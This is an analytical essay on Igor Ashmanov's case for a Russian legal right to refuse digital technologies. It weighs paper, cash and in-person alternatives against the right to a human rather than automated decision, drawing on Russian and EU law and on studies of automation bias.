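# Igor Ashmanov's case for a legal right to refuse digital technologies

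## Who Igor Ashmanov is and what he is asking for

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software entrepreneur and a member of the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights (the Human Rights Council), which advises the president. He wants Russian law to recognise a right to refuse digital technologies, meaning a right to decline a digital service or system without losing what it gives access to. At a Moscow round table in 2020, he spoke of "the right to stop using digital technology as such" and gave his reason: "Without a smartphone, we literally become stripped of our rights." Both remarks appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2020), which reproduces an account of the event dated 27 September 2020.

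This demand is part of Ashmanov's wider position that Russians should keep paper documents, cash and in-person service, and that people rather than algorithms should make the decisions that affect them.

### A critic who sells the technology

Ashmanov studied algebra at Moscow State University. He has worked on language software since the mid-1980s, when he joined the artificial intelligence department of the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre and developed a system for holding a discussion in ordinary language. In 1987 he moved to ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of its developers left for the United States around the time of the 1991 coup attempt, but he stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and two years later Microsoft chose it for the Russian edition of Office.

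Ashmanov then worked on electronic dictionaries at a company he co-founded in 1995. In 1999 he joined Rambler, an early Russian search engine and web portal, to run software research and development. He became chief operating officer in 2001 and left in May of that year. He then founded Ashmanov & Partners, which started the Russian market in search engine optimisation, the work of getting clients' pages to rank high in search results. In 2005 the company moved its artificial intelligence research into a subsidiary, Nanosemantics, which builds chatbots and other conversational software.

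This history makes him a better witness, though a less disinterested one. Among other products, he directed the development of a spam filter, Spamtest. A spam filter decides what happens to an email without a person looking at it, and anyone who has built one knows that it will discard some legitimate emails and that their senders will seldom find out. Officials cannot easily tell him that he fears automated decisions because he does not understand them. He also speaks, to some degree, against his own interest, because chatbots replace clerks at the counter and on the telephone, and a legal right to insist on a clerk would shrink the market for chatbots.

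But public alarm about data leaks is good for a business close to Ashmanov. His wife, Natalya Kaspersky, heads InfoWatch, which sells software to prevent such leaks. Ashmanov & Partners and InfoWatch also set up Kribrum, which monitors social networks for clients, an awkward connection for a critic of mass data collection. His arguments may still be right, but these ties are a reason not to accept them on his authority.

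Ashmanov criticises digitalisation, but he is also among the people the Russian state consults on digital policy. He has sat in working groups on the digital economy at the president's executive office, the State Duma (the lower house of parliament) and the communications ministry, and he has lectured on big data and information warfare at military academies.

### What the Human Rights Council can and cannot do

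*Кто будет защищать права человека в России* (Парло, 2026) describes the Council as Russia's main consultative body on human rights. Nobody has to follow its advice. Under Article 104 of the Russian Constitution, only the president, the government, members of both houses of parliament, regional legislatures and, within their own fields, the two highest courts may bring a bill to the Duma. The Council may not, so one of these would have to introduce any bill that Ashmanov proposes there.

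The president also decides who sits on the council, so a member who argues for a right against the state's own systems keeps his seat only as long as the president allows it. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin added several doctors, a member of the Academy of Sciences and a television presenter. He removed the film director Alexander Sokurov and the lawyer Vladimir Ryakhovsky, according to RT's *Путин исключил режиссёра Сокурова и адвоката Ряховского из состава СПЧ* (2026).

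The Council does have a public voice and access to the president. It writes appeals, and on 3 December 2026 its chair announced letters to the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the International Federation of Journalists about the detention of a Russian television correspondent in the United States (Болдина, *Фадеев заявил о намерении СПЧ обратиться в ООН из-за задержания Акинченко*, 2026). Its members also meet the president once a year, around Human Rights Day on 10 December. That meeting is probably worth more to Ashmanov, who has one legal idea to promote, than the seat itself. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the 2026 meeting was set for 11 December, while he was in Tashkent for a round table on human rights and the use of AI held by the Council and Uzbekistan's National Centre for Human Rights (РИА Новости, *Встреча Путина с Советом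 по правам человека запланирована на 11 декабря*, 2026).

Valery Fadeyev, an adviser to Putin who has chaired the Council since 2019, is an ally who shares much of Ashmanov's worry. In June 2026 he said that the development of digital technology and AI was coming into conflict with some articles of the Constitution, and he called for a public discussion, according to РАПСИ's *Глава СПЧ Фадеев* (2026). A Council statement about digital rights may therefore be the work of Fadeyev or other members rather than Ashmanov.

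Ashmanov probably took his seat after the round table, when he had already made his demand. The 2020 account introduces him as the chief executive of an internet marketing company and does not mention membership, whereas RIA Novosti called him a member in November 2026.

### The systems in dispute

Four Russian systems need a word of explanation for a foreign reader.

Gosuslugi is the state's online portal for public services. People use it to apply for passports and benefits, book doctor's appointments and pay fines, and they can use the same account to log in elsewhere. Under a law of April 2023, the state can also send people military draft notices through their Gosuslugi accounts.

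MAX is a messenger from the internet company VK. The state backs it as the national messenger, and sellers must pre-install it on new phones. It also carries a digital identity document, Digital ID. CNews' *Водительские права больше не нужны. Автовладельцы смогут предъявлять цифровые документы в Мах* (September 2026) reported that drivers would be able to show the traffic police a QR code instead of a paper licence and vehicle registration.

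The Unified Biometric System is a state database of face images and voice recordings. Banks and other organisations can use it to check a person's identity by face or voice instead of by passport.

The digital rouble is a third form of the national currency, alongside cash and money in bank accounts. The Bank of Russia issues it and holds it on its own platform, where every payment leaves a record, unlike a payment in cash. A 2025 law requires the largest banks to offer it from 1 September 2026.

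Each of the four saves some people from queuing or handling paperwork, and people who like using them lose nothing. The case for a right to refuse begins when the older option is removed, or when it officially remains but becomes too slow for anyone to rely on.

### How the position formed

The Council held the 2020 round table online from the press centre of the news agency TASS. Fadeyev opened with a list of harms: bullying and defamation on social networks, manipulation of opinion through advertising and politics, surveillance, fraud, and censorship by commercial companies. He proposed a special commission to deal with them. Ashmanov asked for better and broader information security law to protect what he called a person's digital identity. Victor Naumov, who ran the St Petersburg office of an international law firm, also pressed for the protection of digital identity.

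Ashmanov treats protecting digital identity as much the same as a right to stop using digital technology, but these are different protections. A country could guard its citizens' data perfectly and still leave them no way to see a doctor without a phone, or it could keep every paper form in service and repeatedly leak its databases. His remark about the smartphone concerns the right to stop using digital technology, because better information security would not help a person who has no smartphone.

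His other example was surveillance in schools in Perm, a city in the Urals, where commercial companies had installed cameras and tracking systems as an experiment. The stated aim was to prevent school shootings, which Ashmanov regarded as a pretext. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he argued that children need personal space and that such measures "violate a whole list of human rights".

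The school cameras in Perm are a harder case for his proposal than he seems to have noticed. A clinic can keep a paper form for the one patient who wants it while everyone else uses the portal, but a school cannot film a corridor for every pupil except one. It must either turn the camera off for everyone when one family objects or deny that family the right to refuse. An individual right to refuse works well for documents and payments, but cameras need a general rule on where anybody may install them.

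By July 2026 Ashmanov had broadened his complaint to how Russia is governed. The offenders in his 2020 example were private companies, but now he was blaming the government. In the headline of Накануне.RU's *Игорь Ашманов* (2026), the first half of a two-part interview with a Russian news site, he says the authorities are making a mistake by trying to solve social problems by technical means. Below the headline is a second charge, that personal data leak on a mass scale and nobody answers for it. The first charge fits the Perm cameras closely, since violence among pupils is a social problem and a tracking system is a technical answer to it.

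The charge about leaks has support from elsewhere. Information-security specialists put the growth in the volume of leaked personal data in Russia in 2026 at up to 70%, according to *Недостача данных* (Кодачигов, 2026). The same article covers a proposal from the government's Analytical Centre to free data centres from liability for breaches of the data they hold. That would seem to leave one fewer party to answer for a leak, but some experts expect the opposite effect, because companies would have to guard their own data more carefully. A person whom the state obliges to hand over data bears a risk he did not choose, and the case for a right to refuse grows with that risk.

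The second half of the interview, Накануне.RU's *Ашманов* (2026), covered the blocking of websites, VPNs (tools for getting round such blocks), AI, deepfakes and digitalisation. In its headline, Ashmanov concedes that Russia will not catch up with the United States in AI and calls for "asymmetric" action. Kiselev (2026) reached a harsher verdict the same month in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. Ashmanov objects to compulsion and is plainly not asking Russia to give up AI, since he wants it to find an asymmetric answer there.

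### Whose phrase is "digital totalitarianism"?

"Digital totalitarianism" is a label for Ashmanov's warning that data collection and automated control could leave citizens no way out. There is no good evidence that he coined or even favours the phrase. His 2020 remarks are plainer and smaller in scale, and concern things like a phone people cannot do without or a camera in a school.

Putin's use of the phrase is much better documented. He spoke of digital totalitarianism on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign-policy forum, and likened it to the grim totalitarian past, according to Ведомости's *Путин рассказал о последствиях цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026). RT's *Путин* (2026) reports that he called it inhumane and a dead end. According to Life.ru's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма из-за ИИ* (2026), he warned of a new attempt to strip people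 of their individuality and press everyone into one template through *chuzhie* algorithms. The Russian word can mean both "other people's" and "foreign".

That word shows how the two men's warnings differ. Putin's need not apply to Gosuslugi and MAX, since both are Russian, but Ashmanov's must, because a person without a smartphone in Russia struggles to get by among Russian services.

People across Russian politics use similar phrases but disagree about who is imposing digital control. Konstantin Malofeev, founder of the conservative channel Tsargrad, warned in August 2026 of "technofascism" and a "digital concentration camp" behind Silicon Valley's promises, as reported in Lenta.ru's *Малофеев предупредил о риске технофашизма и цифрового концлагеря* (2026). The opposition politician Gozman (2023), in *Why we shouldn't be surprised by Russia's 'digital draft notices'*, used "digital Gulag"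 to refer to the Russian state. He thought its electronic draft notices were a logical step after its legal practice of recent years. In academic writing, *Digital human rights* makes a related case, analysing how digital regimes of control over a population could form and how government institutions could merge with the technology corporations that own the tools. These examples suggest that many people share Ashmanov's diagnosis, and that he is distinctive in emphasising a legal way to opt out.

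### Two claims inside one demand

That remedy contains two claims, either of which could be granted without the other. The first is to a non-digital alternative, meaning a paper, cash or in-person way of getting the same service or meeting the same duty. The second is to a human decision, which requires a person, not an algorithm, to decide matters that affect someone's rights.

Having a non-digital alternative is different from having a person make the decision. Suppose a pensioner hands a paper form to a clerk, who types it into a computer, and the software automatically rejects her application. Her grandson applies online through Gosuslugi, and an official reads his application and rules on it.

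The two claims also require different resources. Alternatives require counters, printed forms and staff for the minority who want them. Human decisions require an official's time in every case the right covers, including the cases of people who are happy with computers. In his reported remarks from 2020, Ashmanov argues for a way to live without the devices but does not discuss who should decide, so the claim to a human decision needs separate support.

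## The right to paper documents, cash and in-person service

Ashmanov's demand for a life without a smartphone does not specify who could refuse, whom they could refuse, or what they might lose by refusing. *Human Rights and Digital Choice* (Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk, 2025), a study of European law, answers these questions more fully. It proposes giving the right to individuals but not to companies, which might go offline to escape scrutiny. The state would have the greatest duty, to offer every public service in person, by phone or on paper. Banks, clinics and utilities would have to offer non-digital access to key services "without extra fees or delay". Employers would have few duties, perhaps only to allow non-digital ways of working where feasible. The study does not list shops, but a right to pay in cash is of little use unless shops have to accept it.

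Read literally, "without delay" is too strict, because paper forms take time to deliver and type in. A fairer standard would give paper and online applicants the same price, legal deadline and result, though people who prefer the counter would still have to travel to it. This would answer most of the complaint that counters are slow, since anyone in a hurry could still use the portal. Price needs closer attention, because a discount for using the portal is in effect a surcharge on paper. For several years, Russians who applied through Gosuslugi paid 30% less in state fees.

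Volos (2025), who teaches private law at HSE University in Moscow, defines the right more narrowly in *The principle of dispositivity in Civil Law*. Volos would guarantee refusal only in the procedures for exercising constitutional rights. Under this rule, a woman could insist on applying for her pension on paper, because social security is a constitutional right and applying is a procedure, but she could not insist that the pension fund keep its accounts on paper. This is a sensible limit on what the state owes, but it would probably not cover paying cash at a supermarket.

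### Refusing consent and staying offline

The right to withhold consent to data processing is different from a right to offline service. The lawyer Kirill Dozmarov explained in RT's *Адвокат Дозмаров* (2026) that when a service updates its terms, users can decline the optional permissions and keep the main service. But they still need the service, and usually the phone it runs on. According to CNews, the digital ministry proposed a single platform in August 2026 for managing consents, but this would not remove that need.

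Kużelewska and her co-authors defend a wider right, the right not to use the internet. By this they mean that nobody should have to go online to exercise their rights or run their daily affairs. They accept that a person may want to stay offline for no particular reason. A claim to a non-digital alternative concerns one transaction at a time, so somebody who spends all day online can still make it when she wants to pay for her groceries in cash.

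Kużelewska and colleagues think a separate human right to stay offline is unrealistic for now and also unnecessary, because existing European rights to privacy, free expression and equal treatment already protect people who stay offline. They point to a June 2022 ruling by France's highest administrative court. The court found no general right to paper procedures but ruled online-only immigration applications illegal because the government had offered no alternative to people who could not use them. Wallonia, in Belgium, passed a decree in 2021 keeping all administrative procedures available on paper, and some Swiss cantons have since written a right to an offline life into their constitutions.

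Much of this reasoning rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Russians cannot rely on because Russia ceased to be a party to it in September 2022. In Russia, the right would have to come from the Constitution or new legislation, which makes the case for an explicit law stronger there than in the countries the study covers.

### Leaks, and the trouble with cash

Four premises carry the argument for the right:

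- Personal data leak and nobody answers for it.
- Systems fail, or somebody switches them off.
- A person with one digital identity can lose access to everything at once.
- A voluntary service becomes compulsory once the alternative disappears.

Ashmanov states the premise about leaks in his July 2026 interview with Накануне.RU, and his 2020 remark about the smartphone comes close to stating the premise about compulsion. Outages and the loss of a single digital identity appear in neither his reported 2020 remarks nor the headlines of his 2026 interviews, so the evidence for those two premises comes from other people.

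The rising volume of leaked data supports him, but "nobody answers" is too strong. Since May 2025, the law has allowed fines of up to 3% of annual revenue for companies that leak personal data a second time. It is unclear how often the state will impose such fines or whether it will hold its own agencies to the same standard.

A bigger difficulty is that leaks are a reason to collect less data, and data from a paper form can end up in a leaky database too. Engineers can also reduce the harm from leaks without preserving in-person service. In August 2026 the digital ministry proposed a cryptographic identifier that contains no personal data in readable form, according to SecurityLab's *Пароли уходят на второй план, личность будут подтверждать токеном* (2026). If it works as described, a thief would learn much less from a stolen identifier than from a stolen passport scan.

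The leak argument works much better for cash, because a shop can accept banknotes without collecting the customer's name, which could later leak.

Officials may object that cash helps tax evaders. This is less of a concern in ordinary retail, because Russian tills send sales data to the tax service whether the customer pays by card or in cash. But cash still helps people who pay bribes or unregistered wages. A sensible law would protect the right to buy bread with banknotes while limiting their use for buying flats.

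Forged paper documents are also a problem, but a forger has to present each one in person and convince a clerk that it is real, while a thief with somebody's login can work from another country.

### When the network goes down

Since 2025 the Russian authorities have repeatedly cut mobile internet in one region after another, usually citing drone attacks. In the opinion column *In Free Fall*, Kolesnikov (2026) argues that the Kremlin is getting rid of modern communications in the name of "security", and compares this to giving up the steam engine or plumbing. He objects to the state taking the internet away, whereas Ashmanov objects to being made to use it. A state can do both at once, and the shutdowns then hurt people who need an app for everything more than people who never installed one.

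The digital ministry's partial answer is a "white list" of approved services, including Gosuslugi and MAX, that are meant to stay reachable during a deliberate shutdown. The list does not help with a power cut, a broken phone or a failure at the service itself.

In an outage, in-person service may fail along with the online portal if the clerk depends on the same database. Cash and printed licences keep working, so outages are a better reason to keep cash and paper documents than to keep in-person service.

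Running both paper and digital services costs more than running one system, and the cost per paper user rises as other people move online. Russia would not have to build a network from scratch, because it already runs walk-in public service centres across the country under the name My Documents. A paper route can be worth keeping even when few people use it, just as the state pays for ambulances that are idle part of the day. But the state could quietly shift the cost to the people who refuse digital services.

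An Interior Ministry plan from November 2026 shows how that might happen. Businesses already have to check customers' passports, and the ministry now wants to charge them for the checks, hoping to raise 120 billion roubles a year, according to SecurityLab's *Проверять паспорта обязали, теперь хотят брать за это деньги* (2026). Businesses fear that services will become more expensive for the public. If banks and phone companies passed the charge on only to customers who bring a paper passport, those customers could still use paper but would have to pay extra.

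### Losing everything at once

In the best-documented example of Russians losing digital services en masse, foreign companies withdrew or withheld services from people in Russia. In *Проблема «цифровой отмены» граждан России*, the HSE University lawyer Diskin (2024) calls this "digital cancellation". His list includes the AI services ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, the game shop Steam, and PlayStation Network, which Sony closed even to customers who had already paid. Sony also kept the network closed in Kazakhstan, on the grounds that Russians could open bank accounts there.

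Diskin concedes that sanctions on Russian banks make paid services hard to deliver, but he does not think they explain the rest. By his count, Google offered Gemini in 239 countries but not in Russia, where it still ran its search engine and YouTube. He infers from this pattern that companies are colluding to discriminate by nationality. His evidence does not establish collusion, because companies facing the same legal and political risks can reach the same decision independently.

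His facts are more relevant here than his legal conclusion. People lost things they had paid for because of where they lived, and they could do nothing to get them back. He proposes that Russia take international legal action to win discrimination claims, so he wants more access to digital services. The option of using paper forms would not help a gamer who has lost his game library.

The foreign withdrawals are relevant to Ashmanov's case because they show the danger of depending on a provider that can shut out a whole group. They involved many companies, however, and a Russian who lost one service could often find a domestic substitute, whereas Gosuslugi has none. A person who keeps his passport, licence and benefits behind one account could lose access to all of them through a single block, error or stolen password.

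A right to paper documents would give only partial protection. A clerk who checks a paper passport against the Interior Ministry's records will turn its owner away if the records list it as invalid. In July 2026 the news site 161.ru ran an article on how Russian passports become invalid, under a headline quoting a woman who "became invisible to the system". She would have needed a quick way to correct the record, which a paper document does not provide.

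### Is anybody forced today?

Officials can reply that the older options still exist, and on passports they are right. In July 2026 Vladimir Vasenin, the press chief of the Interior Ministry's Moscow directorate, said that the digital copy in the Gosuslugi app did not fully replace a paper passport. A 2025 government decree limits where people can use the copy, according to Звезда's *В МВД рассказали, в каких случаях электронный паспорт заменит бумажный* (2026). Vasenin's examples of permitted uses were public events, telecoms, post offices, hotels, public services and proof of age in shops.

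A month earlier Arkady Trachuk, head of Goznak, the state company that prints Russia's banknotes and passports, had said he saw no clear need to abandon the paper passport. He said he would have called the change urgent ten years ago, but online services now do much of what a chip card would have done, and people still need a primary document. He added that a more advanced document would be useful, though. His remarks appear in Прайм's *Глава Гознака не видит необходимости отказываться от бумажных паспортов* (2026).

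Neither man promised anything, and either position could change with a new decree. Statutes give firmer protection, though it varies a good deal:

| What a person wants | What the law gives | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| A public service without the portal | Article 5 of the 2010 law on public services lets applicants choose among the forms the legislation provides | A federal law can make a particular service electronic-only |
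| To pay in cash | Article 16.1 of the consumer protection law obliges sellers to offer cash at the customer's choice | It covers consumers, so businesses paying each other cannot use it |
| To keep face and voice out of the system | Article 11 of the personal data law bars organisations from denying service to people who refuse to give biometrics | Exceptions exist, and since 2025 foreigners have needed biometrics to buy a SIM card |
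| To live without a state number | Almost nothing in the case of SNILS, the pension insurance number | Jobs and pensions depend on it |

The exception for electronic-only services is the most serious weakness. Parliament can use it to make services electronic-only one at a time, each by an ordinary law and perhaps for a decent reason, without abolishing the general choice between paper and the online portal.

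SNILS is an example of a compulsory system that people cannot leave. Petrova and Martyanov (2020), in *The Way Out of the Matrix*, examined lawsuits by Russians who wanted the state to cancel their numbers. Most were religious believers who objected to receiving what they saw as a second name. The courts refused because the law contains no procedure for cancellation. Some judges noted that a believer could change the number, but the plaintiffs wanted no number at all. In 2013 a court in Krasnoyarsk confirmed that the state could not pay a pension without one, so a woman who refused the number on religious grounds went without her pension. The Labour Code also requires SNILS for an employment contract.

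The presidential administration had taken a very different position in reply to a 2014 appeal from Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, calling any form of compulsion to use electronic identifiers inadmissible. Petrova and Martyanov show that this assurance did not help the people who went to court. The contrast between the assurance and the court outcomes is the best Russian evidence that official promises of choice offer little protection without a statute.

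Still, SNILS is an accounting number, and a person can have one without owning a phone. The woman in Krasnoyarsk wanted to stay out of the register, which a non-digital alternative could not have allowed her to do.

Voluntary systems can become compulsory, but some fail, and the same article describes two examples. Russia introduced a universal electronic card in 2013 and stopped issuing it in 2017. In 2019 Maxim Akimov, a deputy prime minister, announced that Russia would stop issuing old-style passports during 2022, but paper passports are still in use.

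### MAX Digital ID, step by step

The identity document in MAX is a good test of the claim about creeping compulsion, because it took on new uses quickly in 2026.

The till company Evotor has introduced age checks in shops through Digital ID in Max, and described them as a new standard for retail from 1 September, according to CNews' *«Эвотор» внедрила проверку возраста покупателя через «Цифровой ID» в Max* (2026). The cashier scans a QR code on the customer's phone, and the till then allows the sale or the cashier removes the goods. Customers could still show a passport instead, according to the same announcement.

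The code has a privacy advantage over a passport because the shop receives no personal data from the check, whereas a passport shows the cashier a name and date of birth. But Index on Censorship's *Googling anything against the authorities is a crime* (2026) reported that critics object to how much metadata MAX gathers and how many permissions it requests on a phone. A customer who uses the code to keep his name from the cashier may therefore reveal more about himself to the messenger.

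Driving documents followed in late November, when Max added the option to show them digitally, according to CNews' *В «Макс» появилась возможность предъявлять водительские права и СТС* (2026). Government decree No. 1088 lets drivers show them in digital form or on paper, so the CNews headline that licences were "no longer needed" overstated the change. A driver whose phone battery dies will still need the physical card.

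In October the Labour Ministry proposed letting pensioners use the MAX digital ID on a par with a passport when collecting their pensions at post offices, according to Ведомости's *Минтруд предложил принимать цифровое удостоверение Max при выдаче пенсий* (2026). On the same day Ведомости reported that Sevastopol had temporarily lost electricity after a Ukrainian attack. Pensioners there would have had good reason to bring their passports, since a power cut can make a digital ID unusable.

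People could still use paper documents at each step, so MAX has not replaced the passport. But each new use makes the digital document more convenient to carry and gives the state less reason to maintain the paper option. People may well feel pressure to go digital before any legal ban on paper, for instance if cashiers get used to the code and start treating a passport as a nuisance. For documents, the right Ashmanov wants would change little in daily life now, but it would later stop a decree from dropping the words "as well as on paper".

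### A summons nobody has to hand over

The right is harder to apply to military call-up, because the state is imposing a duty and many recipients would rather not hear about it. Under the traditional procedure, an official delivers the paper summons in person and the recipient signs for it, or an adult relative agrees to take it, according to *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a guide from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Russia has now also introduced electronic summonses nationwide. The researcher Huseyn Aliyev, whom the EUAA cites, dates the first to March 2025 and says their number grew after July of that year.

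Under the law of April 2023, a summons counts as served seven days after it appears in the electronic register, even if the man has never opened it or has deleted his Gosuslugi account. He may not leave the country, and if he fails to report within twenty days, he also loses the right to drive, register property and take out a loan. Paper summonses still exist, but the state no longer needs to issue one for these time limits to begin.

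The electronic draft summons is the clearest example of a digital system that Russians cannot opt out of, and also the one where the state has the best reason to resist an opt-out. If only a signed paper summons counted, a man could put off his call-up by not answering the door, as many did before. A right to refuse the electronic summons would therefore amount to a right to avoid the draft, which Ashmanov has not asked for in his reported remarks.

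A weaker rule would meet the objection. The state could keep its register but also send every summons by registered post. The seven days would start only when the letter arrived or the post office recorded a failed delivery. Men who wanted to hide would gain a few days at most, and a man with no phone would get a warning before he lost his right to drive.

Volos's formula would not require even this much, because it protects the way people exercise their constitutional rights, and the Constitution makes military service a duty. Going to court is a constitutional right, however, so under his formula a man could insist on paper for his appeal against a summons that existed only in a register.

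## The right to a decision made by a human

Ashmanov's wish to live without a smartphone is easier to document than any demand he made about who should make decisions. The closest evidence of such a demand comes from two texts he produced with other people. Both appear in Naumov (2024), *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, an article by the lawyer who spoke alongside him at the 2020 round table.

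In early 2020 Ashmanov and his wife were among those who proposed a new chapter of the Constitution on digital matters. Their draft would have let citizens refuse digital technologies without losing any of their rights. The following year Ashmanov was the first-named author of a Council report, which Naumov helped to write. The report argued that a citizen may refuse, without giving a reason, to deal with the state and society electronically.

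Neither passage establishes whether a person or software makes the decision, since software can also reject a paper application. Neither specifically reserves decisions about courts, benefits, credit, medicine or policing for people. The Council did add a presumption that no technological revolution changes human nature or basic rights. Someone who could once put his case to an official could cite this presumption to argue that he still can, but that is an inference. The detailed arguments for human decisions come from other people.

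### Four protections that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit and the state turns her down because its database lists a car that she has already sold. Any of four rights might help her:

- **A human decision:** an official reads her application and rules on it.
- **Human review:** software turns her down, and an official looks at the case again if she complains.
- **An explanation:** the letter tells her that the car was the reason.
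- **Notice:** the letter tells her that software made the decision.

The explanation would probably help her most, and it takes little effort to provide. Once she knows about the car, she can send in the sale contract. An official who decided her case personally would look at the same database and might well turn her down too. A human decision matters more where the law leaves room for judgement, as when a court decides how often a father may see his children.

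Ashmanov's general position calls for a decision made by a human, the most expensive of the four options. His two joint texts come closer to requiring notice that a system is in use, since people cannot refuse a system they don't know about.

### Who answers for the machine

The most common argument for human decisions is that a machine cannot be held responsible. Few people dispute the premise. In September 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office accepted that AI itself bears no responsibility and proposed dividing it among the developer, the organisation that installed the system and the person who used the result, according to Парламентская газета's *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* (2026).

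But somebody can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A railway pays for a crash that a faulty signal causes, although no employee chose to crash the train. The Justice Ministry seems to view AI this way. Vladimir Kochetkov, one of its department directors, said in November 2026 that the law already makes officials liable for their decisions, including those they make with AI, according to РАПСИ's *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения* (2026). If he is right, the premise supports strict liability for the state and does not require a person to decide every case.

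The legal scholars Позднышов and Непранов (2024) make a related charge in *Искусственный интеллект и цифровые технологии как факторы формирования нового поколения прав человека и гражданина*. They argue that the impersonality of AI in effect lets people avoid responsibility and legitimise any decision. Making officials formally liable does not fully solve this problem, because an official who is liable for thousands of decisions he has never read will either escape punishment or suffer it unfairly. Dividing liability three ways could make matters worse for the woman with the car, because each party could send her to the other two. She would do better with a rule that let her sue the agency and left the agency to recover its money from the developer.

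### Errors, and the officials who also make them

Позднышов and Непранов also report that experts find neural networks' decisions hard to audit, and that someone can plant hidden exceptions to a system's rules by tampering with its training data. If an agency cannot reconstruct how a decision was made, the person affected cannot easily contest it.

This is a good argument against opaque systems, but a lot of official software only applies simple rules, such as an income limit. Anybody can check a rule like that, and it is easier to contest than an official's hunch. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an essay on automated decisions and human rights, describes optimists who expect automation to make decisions more predictable and efficient, and critics who fear arbitrariness, inequality and new forms of social control. There are examples to support both views. A faulty program can wrong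 everybody in the country at once, but it leaves a record, whereas a prejudiced clerk may wrong people for years without leaving any pattern that a lawyer could prove.

Automation is hardest to defend in the courts, though some Russian scholars of court procedure try. They expect AI to replace human judges sooner or later, a view Tumanov (2024) discusses in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* Tumanov defends the older principles in Article 10 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which promises a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Viktor Momotov, a judge of the Russian Supreme Court, objects that justice and mercy are human notions, according to Interfax's *Artificial intelligence should not replace judges*.

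Russian criminal courts acquit fewer than 1% of defendants. Many of the rest plead guilty, but the figure is still little evidence that judges weigh each case afresh, so it is unclear how much mercy defendants would lose if a machine replaced the judge. The low acquittal rate is nevertheless a poor argument for a robot judge, because a system trained on past verdicts would learn the same tendency to convict.

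### Being an object of management

In July 2026, Fadeyev expressed the fear that people will become an "object of management". Valery Zorkin, who chairs the Constitutional Court, had raised a similar worry the month before. He called for legal "red lines" against total control, dehumanisation and loss of control over AI, according to Коммерсантъ's *Восстание против машин* (2026).

The argument from dignity would hold even if the software were accurate and someone were accountable for its decisions. A woman whom a program correctly turns down may still feel wronged if nobody has listened to her. But human clerks can ignore people too, and bureaucracies treated people as files long before computers, so dignity seems to require a hearing before someone with the power to change the outcome.

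Human review can provide that hearing if it comes soon enough. Missed benefit payments can be made up later, but nobody can give back a month spent in prison or away from a child. This is a reason to require a human decision for detention, child custody and some medical treatment, and to accept prompt human review for most payments and fines.

### When the human only signs

The right to a human decision assumes that the human will exercise independent judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence, makes that doubtful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right,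 but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

The study's participants were specialists who examined the evidence themselves and had no queue of cases waiting. An official who has to clear a hundred files in a morning is unlikely to do better.

In public administration, by contrast, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Their three Dutch experiments had 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. The two results are compatible, because people may defer to any adviser who sounds competent. If so, replacing the software with a human expert would not make the official who signs the decision any more careful.

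Police detained Alexander Tsvetkov, a Russian hydrologist, in 2023 over murders committed some twenty years earlier, after face-recognition software found a 55% match between him and an old sketch. He spent about ten months in custody, although colleagues said he had been on an expedition with them at the time of the murders. Investigators and judges made every decision in the case, so a right to a human decision would not have helped him if it required only a person's signature.

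A useful right would therefore have to specify what the human does. That person should have the whole file, enough time to read it and the authority to overrule the software. Recording their own view before seeing the software's recommendation would probably also help, though it would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### What Russian and European law already require

Russia has had a rule on automated decisions for years, in Article 16 of its personal data law. It resembles Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data:

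| | Russia, Article 16 | EU, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal consequences or otherwise affect a person's rights and legitimate interests | Gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Exceptions | Written consent, or a federal law that includes safeguards | Explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or a law that includes safeguards |
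| What the person can demand | An account of how the decision is made and what may follow from it, a chance to object, and an answer within 30 days | After consent or under a contract, a human's intervention and a chance to state a view and contest the decision |

The Russian ban has no exception for contracts, which makes it look stricter, but a bank can ask for written consent along with the loan application, and somebody who needs the loan will sign. The Russian remedy is also weaker. The organisation must consider an objection, but Article 16 does not require a person to review it, so software could reject both the application and the objection.

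Both rules depend on the word "solely", so an agency can try to escape them by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Article 16 has no comparable wording on scores. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions*, calls the EU a pioneer in regulating AI, which seems fair on this point.

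Some Russian lawyers want a more absolute rule. Talia Khabrieva, who directs the government's institute of legislation and comparative law, proposed three rules for AI in public administration in October 2026. The main one is that a robot must not make decisions and may only assist, according to Куликов (2026), *Правоведы предложили закрепить три правила применения ИИ властью*. Unlike an individual right, this rule would protect people who never think to object. But if an official always agrees with the robot, the robot is in effect making the decisions.

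### Naumov's right to refuse AI

Naumov bases his argument on consent. He dates his idea of a right to refuse digital technologies to about 2020, and in the 2024 article he applies it to AI. He argues that the technology has become too complicated for its users to understand, that nobody has properly assessed the risks, and that nobody asked people whether they wanted it. He compares the individual to a customer who must accept a company's standard contract or go without. The law already protects such customers as the weaker party, and he would extend that protection to people dealing with digital systems.

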